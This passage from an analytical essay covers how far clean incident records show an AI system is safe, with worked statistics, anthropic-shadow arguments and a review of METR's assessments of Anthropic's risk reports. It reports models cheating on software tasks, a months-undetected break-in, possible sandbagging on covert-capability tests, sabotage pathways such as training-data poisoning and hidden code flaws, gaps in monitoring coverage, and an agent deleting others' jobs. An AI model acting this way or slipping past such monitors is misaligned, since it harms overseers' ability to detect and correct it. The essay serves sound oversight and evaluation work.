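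The calculation assumes that each version has a constant death rate, that one mile doesn't affect the next, and that the assessor can justify both levels of confidence. It applies equally to the same car in a new city, or to the same AI system with a new group of customers. For an AI model, the second level of confidence will often be the hardest of these assumptions to justify. A developer can rerun the old tests after retraining a model, but those tests cover only the failures the developer already knew to look for. Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 depended on this kind of confidence, since it relied partly on the model's close resemblance to its predecessors.

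### Limiting the loss while evidence builds up

A developer with little evidence about a new version can release it to a few people first. In staged deployment, each period without an incident allows a somewhat larger release, and an incident stops the process.

Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", a formal version for self-driving cars that Bishop and colleagues developed. Before each stage, the assessor uses the record so far to calculate a conservative lower bound on the chance of getting through a limited future period without a failure. Safety over a limited period is much easier to support than lifelong safety. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen 1,000 clean sessions should put the probability that the next 100 will all be clean at 91%, but the probability that the next 10,000 will all be clean at only 9%.

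Suppose a new assistant causes one incident in every 1,000 sessions, which its developer doesn't know. If the developer releases it for a million sessions at once, it will cause about 1,000 incidents. If the developer instead plans four stages of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million sessions, and stops after any stage with a reported incident, the expected number depends on q:

| Reporting probability (q) | Incidents expected before the release stops or ends |
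|---|---|
| 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 43 |
| 1% | 430 |
| 0 | 1,111 |

Staging prevents nearly all of the harm when reporting is perfect, but none when the record captures no incidents, because the developer then continues through every stage. The assistant is equally dangerous in every row, and the rows differ only in the developer's ability to find out about the harm and stop.

Staging also works only if incidents become known before the next stage begins. If an AI system gives bad financial advice that takes a year to cause losses, a developer that moves to the next stage every month will finish all four stages before the first complaint arrives.

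The Utah prescription pilots change mainly in the amount of checking from stage to stage. In Nolla Health's pilot, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, and finding no bad ones would put the upper bound on the rate of bad prescriptions at 3%. The later stages allow more prescriptions, but with less checking, a bad one is less likely to be recorded. A cautious plan would first add patients while keeping the same checks, then reduce the checks. If something went wrong, the state would also have a better idea of which change was responsible.

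### Rare, very large losses

Staging works best against incidents common enough to appear while the release is still small, and much less well against an event that happens once in 50 years. An event with a 2% chance of happening each year will be missing from two years of data 96% of the time (0.98 × 0.98). Its absence is therefore only 1.04 times as likely if the event is impossible as if it happens once in 50 years. An observer would have to wait about 150 years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

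Rare events can still account for most of the expected harm. Suppose an AI system that manages payments makes ten small errors a year, costing $10,000 each, and also has a 2% yearly chance of a failure that costs $1 billion:

| | Chance or number per year | Cost of each | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors | 10 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Large failure | 2% | $1 billion | $20 million |

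The large failure accounts for 99.5% of the expected cost, but there is a 96% chance that two years of records will contain only the small errors. Averaging those losses would give a yearly cost of $100,000, about 200 times too low. If the developer then halved the number of small errors, the recorded losses would also halve, but the expected cost would fall by only 0.25%.

Pooling records from many users helps if the event can happen to each of them separately. If 1,000 companies each had an independent 2% yearly chance of a large failure, two years of records would contain about 40 failures, so finding none would be very strong evidence that the real chance is lower. But if the failure would hit every company at once, for example because they all install the same faulty update, the pooled records provide only two years of evidence, however many companies they cover.

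Catastrophic failures of widely used AI models are more likely to affect many customers at once, since customers run copies of the same few models. Chatbots have been in mass use only since late 2022, and a one-in-50-year event has a 92% chance of not occurring in four years. The yearly chance has probably changed over that time too, given how quickly the models and their uses have changed.

An assessor therefore has to estimate large losses by breaking them into steps. For the payment system, the steps might be a wrong instruction, a failed check and a delay before anyone stops the transfers. The developer can test each step separately, and near misses on the same causal path can help refine the estimate. The estimate will be rough, and it depends on somebody having thought of the path. But $5 million or $80 million a year would be much closer to the truth than $100,000.

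### Disasters that would leave no observers

Some disasters would be missing from any record because nobody would be left to keep one. Humans could never discover that an asteroid wiped out their species a million years ago. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes people underestimate the risk of such events. (The word "anthropic" refers here to the existence of observers and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

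Their simplest model assumes that, over a million years, there is a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and intelligent life would survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with observers, of which only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

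The gap grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. If every eruption killed everyone, no observer would find one in the past, however often eruptions happened. Ćirković and his co-authors concluded that for disasters certain to extinguish humanity, people should have no confidence in estimates based on history.

Ćirković and colleagues applied this to a well-known argument about particle colliders. In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees reasoned that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon for billions of years without destroying them, at higher energies than any collider would produce in the near future. Ćirković and colleagues replied that this is not reassuring, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived.

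Critics accept the arithmetic but deny that it justifies a correction. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, imagined a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Observers who see a blue sky tend to have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate suggests. But if they know how many catastrophes there were, the colour of the sky gives them no further information about the risk. Crisford argued that being alive likewise gives no further information to observers who know that number.

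Thomas (2024) developed the objection in detail in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. In his view, the original argument includes only one of the two effects that survival has on the estimate. Given that humanity survived, a low number of past eruptions suggests that the true rate is higher than the observed rate. But a long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

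The cancellation is easy to check with numbers. Suppose humanity has lived through eleven periods with one eruption, and again has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The candidates for the chance of an eruption in each period are 1 in 2 and 1 in 11:

| Evidence | Which rate it favours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all eleven periods | 1 in 11 | 281 to 1 |
| Given survival, there was one eruption | 1 in 2 | 3.9 to 1 |
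| Both together | 1 in 11 | 72 to 1 |

Someone estimating a coin's bias would get the same ratio of 72 to 1 after one head in eleven tosses. The chance of surviving an eruption doesn't affect the answer, because for a given number of eruptions, the chance that all of them were survivable is the same at either rate. The factor of 5.5 correctly describes what survivors on many planets would find, but people who know their own planet's history shouldn't multiply their estimate by it.

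Thomas also explained why this differs from ordinary survivorship bias. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their survival is almost no evidence about the diet, since the researcher would probably have found ten even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached 100, their survival would be strong evidence that the diet is healthy. The strength of the evidence depends on how the survivors were selected. Thomas imagined a Martian studying Earth from a safe distance to decide which case humanity resembles. She could have observed a fatal eruption, so she would clearly count its absence as evidence of a low rate. A human who knows the same history has essentially the same evidence, so Thomas argued that both should reach the same estimate.

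Thomas applied the same reasoning to later work. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated that humanity's 200,000 years of existence favour a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. They worried that this ratio might mislead if a species needs a long time to develop before it can study its own past. In the extreme case, their adjusted calculation gives those 200,000 years no weight. Thomas objected that the adjustment treats humanity's long survival as background knowledge when it is part of the evidence. When he counted it as evidence, the million-to-one ratio returned.

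Thomas's premise most open to dispute is that people should match their beliefs to known chances in normal situations, such as tossing a coin. Some philosophers start instead from an imaginary state in which a person doesn't yet know who they are. The number of people who ever live can then affect how likely each history seems, which may change the result of the calculation. Thomas expected this to remain controversial, but he thought it would be odd if ordinary reasoning about coins depended on how many people a toss would bring into existence.

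Some later writers kept the anthropic shadow, including Turchin (2022). In *A Pin and a Balloon*, he thought that in most plausible cases the correction would shorten the Earth's expected habitable future by only a factor of ten to a hundred. He was more worried that a catastrophe might be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off. That worry depends on the assumption that our survival has hidden a high rate of catastrophes. Thomas rejects that assumption, and his calculation makes it hard to defend without the disputed starting point.

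The anthropic shadow does not affect the record of ordinary AI incidents, because an unapproved discount, a harmful prescription or a break-in at another company leaves people alive to report it. Ćirković and his co-authors limited their argument to poorly understood hazards that could have destroyed humanity or its ancestors, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash. For an AI disaster that would kill everyone, the short history of the technology is a bigger problem than the anthropic shadow, because even with a 10% chance of disaster each year, four years would pass without one 66% of the time.

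## Judging a real claim from start to finish

Suppose a company sells an AI agent for office work and announces that customers have run it for ten million sessions without a serious incident. A hospital is considering buying it and wants to know how often the agent might send confidential files to an outsider without permission. By the rule of three, ten million sessions without a leak put the upper bound at 0.3 leaks per million sessions. The hospital's assessor then checks what those ten million sessions consisted of.

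The agent can leak a file only if it has access to both confidential files and the open internet. It had both in only 100,000 sessions (1%), which raises the bound to 30 leaks per million such sessions.

Next, the assessor asks whether the company would have noticed a leak. Its staff once planted 50 fake leaks, and the usual monitoring caught 10 of them, so q is about 20% and the bound rises to 150 per million.

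Finally, the company retrained the agent halfway through the period, and it can't show that the new version handles confidential files the way the old one did. Counting only the new version's exposures halves the total to 50,000 and raises the bound to 300 per million.

That is a thousand times the original bound, even though everything in the announcement is true. If customers run a million sessions with this kind of access next year, the record is consistent with up to 300 leaks, of which the company would find out about roughly 60. The 300 is an upper bound rather than a forecast, and the true number may well be zero.

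### Which input matters most

The bound is 3 divided by the product of four inputs, so halving any input doubles the bound. The input the assessor knows least about therefore matters most. Each row of the next table changes only one input. The range for q is what an assessor might have guessed before the company planted any leaks.

| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Upper bound per million exposures |
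|---|---|---|---|
| Total sessions | 10 million | 9 to 11 million | 333 to 273 |
| Share with the necessary access | 1% | 0.5% to 2% | 600 to 150 |
| Share run by the current version | 50% | 10% to 100% | 1,500 to 150 |
| Reporting probability (q) | 20% | 2% to 50% | 3,000 to 120 |

The session total in the company's announcement hardly matters. The reporting probability, q, matters most, and a modest test narrows it considerably. Catching ten of 50 planted leaks gives a 95% interval for q of 10% to 34%, so the bound lies between about 600 and 180. After that test, the largest uncertainty is how much of the record comes from the current version. The 10% in that row would apply if the company had updated the agent again near the end of the period.

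The bound is about 33,000 leaks per million exposures, or one in 30, if all four inputs are at the unfavourable end of their ranges, and 27 per million if all four are at the favourable end. An assessor who had only the announcement could not tell which figure was closer to the truth.

### What waiting can add

The assessor also wants to know how likely the agent is to be unsafe, meaning here that it leaks files in at least 300 of every million exposures. Before seeing the record, the assessor puts that chance at 20%. There is also a 10% chance (m) that the monitoring could never detect this agent's leaks, perhaps because the agent compresses and encrypts files before sending them, a method none of the planted leaks used.

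An agent that barely counts as unsafe would have produced three reports on average, if the monitoring could detect its leaks at all. The lack of reports lowers the chance that the agent is unsafe from 20% to about 3.5%. Further clean sessions can't lower the chance below about 2.4%, because the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10 to 1 when m is 10%.

Better monitoring would lower the chance more than waiting would. If the company planted encrypted leaks and caught enough of them to bring m down to 1%, the existing record would lower the chance to about 1.5%.

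### METR's March 2026 review

Published claims rarely include enough numbers for this calculation, but an assessor can still work out what each claim depends on. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* described eight ways Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage important work and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) agreed with that rating in its review, published on 12 March, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without "major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

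The clean record mattered to METR because METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's other evidence. Anthropic had tested the model for harmful aims in simulated situations and found none, but METR thought the model could probably tell that the situations were artificial, which makes good behaviour in them less informative. METR also knew of misbehaviour that these tests had missed. For example, it had found 19 runs in its own software tasks in which Opus 4.6 cheated, and five for its predecessor, although the counts weren't strictly comparable. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful aims.

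METR also thought Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

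Public use is fairly good evidence about abilities. Many people try to get as much as they can out of a new model, and those who succeed tend to boast about it, so q for a dramatic new ability should be high. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage, because most of the eight pathways would leave few signs that the public could see:

| Kind of sabotage | Would weeks of public use reveal it? |
|---|---|
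| Copying itself to outside computers and running there | Possibly, if the copies did something conspicuous |
| Hiding flaws in code for later models to exploit | Only if somebody found or used a flaw |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | No, because the effects would appear in those models |
| Doing poor safety research on purpose, or sabotaging research at Anthropic or other AI companies | Probably not, because the work is internal |
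| Running unauthorised copies inside Anthropic | No, only Anthropic's own monitoring could |
| Undermining decisions in major governments | Probably not, because bad advice can look like an honest mistake |

The absence of incidents is still some indirect evidence of safety, because a model with harmful aims might also misbehave in ordinary work, where customers would notice. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of such aims at 5% and thinks that a model with them would have a 30% chance of causing a major public incident within those weeks. Finding no incident lowers the chance of harmful aims to about 3.6%. This is a modest change, and METR treated the record as only one of several reasons for confidence.

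METR was right to prefer the record from a few weeks of Opus 4.6's use to the longer one for earlier models. It had private information about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in scale and training, and thought the differences might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to offer strong assurance. Evidence from Opus 4.6's own use doesn't depend on how similar the two models are.

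Evidence about sabotage inside Anthropic had to come from the company's monitoring. METR recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% of use to nearly 100%. If the monitored tenth were a random sample of sessions, a single act of sabotage would have had at most a 10% chance of being caught this way. If a model had committed sabotage in ten separate sessions, there would have been a 65% chance that at least one of them was monitored. The monitoring was therefore better suited to finding repeated sabotage than a single damaging act.

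Anthropic didn't find the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August, so METR could not have relied on the company to know about every serious incident in testing. METR had asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, but the company could not have disclosed an incident it hadn't found. METR had also suspected in March that other misbehaviour remained undetected, and the break-in confirms this. It doesn't refute METR's statement, which was about public use.

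Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review, so a reader of published reviews might worry that unfavourable ones never appear. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was carrying out a review. If Anthropic had then vetoed it, outsiders could have noticed that it was missing.

### The gap in Anthropic's biological filters

Anthropic published its next major risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. It disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for some users for about eleven months.

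The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording suspicious requests or sending them for review.

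During those months, a contractor could have asked for help with a dangerous virus on these platforms without triggering an alert, and the request would have gone unnoticed until Anthropic searched the raw transcripts. The absence of known misuse before that search was therefore not evidence of safety.

For that search, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately make dangerous requests to test a model. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations on topics with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most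 of the conversations were short.

How far this rules out misuse depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised it. If four people misused the platforms and Sonnet 5 had a 50% chance of flagging each of them, independently of the others, it had a 6% chance of missing all four. The search therefore can't rule out four such people at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, it can't rule out one if the chance of flagging each person was 90%, or 13 if it was 20%. These are small numbers among 50,000 people, but one capable person could be enough for a biological attack.

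The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the search. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of its vendors, where their dangerous requests would have looked like ordinary work. Staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. Even if they judged all 30 correctly, as many as 34 of the 378 could have involved real misuse. Reading the other 348 would take little work compared with scanning 133 million exchanges.

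An assessor also shouldn't assume that nobody would have tried. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO (2026), a local news outlet, reported that some users had tried to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

The search supports a fairly strong claim that misuse on the contractor platforms was rare or absent. It also weakens Anthropic's other clean records, because it shows that a whole group of users can drop out of its monitoring for most of a year. Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which means a higher m. If an assessor raises m for some other part of Anthropic's monitoring from 5% to 15%, the maximum likelihood ratio there falls from 20 to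 about 7.

Anthropic's February risk report did not consider the contractor platforms, so the company revised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The correction was right even though the later search found no clear misuse, because nobody had looked for it in February.

Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms from an outside tip in April. A few contractors had used a flaw to obtain a key to models they weren't supposed to use. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was accessible for about two weeks without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access had been open for several weeks.

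### Inferring safety from a lack of covert misbehaviour

Anthropic also used the August report to argue that its models were very unlikely to have severe, widespread harmful tendencies that it didn't know about. The argument begins with the claim that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities". As thezvi describes the evidence, the models did badly in tests of whether they could:

- reason about a problem without writing the reasoning down;
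- leave important matters out of their written reasoning;
- disguise harmful actions;
- misbehave only in selected situations.

A harmful model that is bad at hiding should eventually show warning signs. On that basis, their absence in monitoring, tests and the use of earlier models is strong evidence of safety.

This is an argument that q is high. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. One false assumption would therefore undermine the arguments from monitoring, tests and earlier models, so an assessor can't treat them as independent. If the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a harmful model would evade all these methods, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10 to 1, however many of them find nothing. A harmful model might also do badly on purpose in tests of its ability to hide.

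Anthropic's monitoring had improved since METR's March review. According to thezvi, one monitor now checked all of the model's output for most internal users in the most common tools for running agents. Another checked a quarter of the cases in which an agent might take an impactful action. To reduce false alarms, a filter screened what the monitors flagged, and staff then read about 50 cases a week. In tests, the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the real problems. Coverage was therefore high, but q was much lower.

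Anthropic still didn't monitor some use inside the company. In one case from the report, an employee whose use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed because an agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. If an agent had quietly copied something instead, the company might not have found out.

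Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but the recent break-ins during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The higher rating fits the evidence better, because the break-ins show that serious misbehaviour could go unnoticed for months, and Anthropic's argument depends on noticing it. They don't show that the models have hidden long-term aims. Thezvi was inclined to call the risk "medium".

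Anthropic had also asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the misalignment section with internal documents. In its review, which Anthropic published, the model wrote that the section was candid but in one place "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed all mention of one of the incidents most informative about the models' alignment. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A reader of the public report therefore can't assume that it describes every incident Anthropic knew about.

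METR reviewed this section of the report in October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues stated that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and that they changed no conclusions during the company's publication checks. Because they worked only from the report, they could judge whether its conclusions followed from the evidence it described, but not whether Anthropic's logs contained incidents the company had missed.

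METR had much more access, including to extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The October and November reviews covered different subjects, so the greater access may not explain why METR disagreed on this point. But when two reviews both rate the risk as low, the one whose reviewers could examine data outside the report deserves more weight.

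### What a developer should publish

A developer that wants others to rely on a clean record should publish the figures they need to check it. The right-hand column fills these in for the office agent:

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| The kind of incident, and who decides what counts | Confidential files sent to an outsider without permission, as judged by the company's security team |
| The versions and dates covered | The current version, January to June |
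| The number of exposures, and how the developer counted them | 50,000 sessions with access to both confidential files and the internet |
| How the developer looked for incidents | Automated monitoring of every session |
| Results with planted incidents | 10 of 50 caught |
| Near misses found in the same search | 12 attempts, all blocked by a permission check |
| What the record leaves out | Internal tests, and customers who turned off logging |
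| Planned changes | Removing the permission check in September |

The last row can matter as much as the bound. If monitoring detected 12 attempts that the permission check stopped, and monitoring detects only one in five, there may have been about 60 attempts. Without the check, some or all of them could have become leaks.

The developer should also say what result would have counted against its claim. METR criticised Anthropic for never saying how often, or in what ways, a model would have to misbehave before the company concluded that the model might have dangerous aims. Without such a standard, a company can explain away each new case as minor.

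### What a regulator should ask

US Representative Greg Casar had asked Anthropic about its break-ins, and a follow-up letter from his office (2026) lists questions that the company had not fully answered. One was which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that the three known incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed on 9 September that there had been others.

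A regulator could add these questions:

- Which users, tools or partners does your monitoring not cover, and when did you last check?
- How did you discover your last three incidents, and how long after they happened?
- If this incident had happened last month, what would have alerted you?
- Do you keep the raw logs, so that someone can search them again?
- Which incidents have you left out of the public version, and may we see them?
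- Who outside the company has searched the logs, and could you have stopped them from publishing?

The question about recent discoveries is especially useful because the answer would be facts rather than a company's opinion of its monitoring. If outside tips or another company's scandal led to most of the discoveries, the company's own routine monitoring probably has a low q.

For the outside search, the regulator should also ask who chose and paid the evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. It also announces that Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Such access lets evaluators check the record itself as well as the company's account of it.

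### Wording the claim

When Anthropic reported its models' unintended actions in October, it said that the cases "identified to date" had minimal real-world impact. That wording allows for cases it hasn't found, whereas "no serious incidents occurred" would not. A careful claim also needs the number of exposures, the quality of the search and the resulting bound. For the office agent, the company could write:

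> From January to June, the current version of our agent ran in 50,000 sessions where it could have sent confidential files to an outsider. We know of no case in which it did so without permission. But our monitoring caught only 10 of 50 planted leaks, so the true rate of unauthorized leaks could be as high as about 300 per million such sessions, or higher if real leaks are harder to catch than planted ones.
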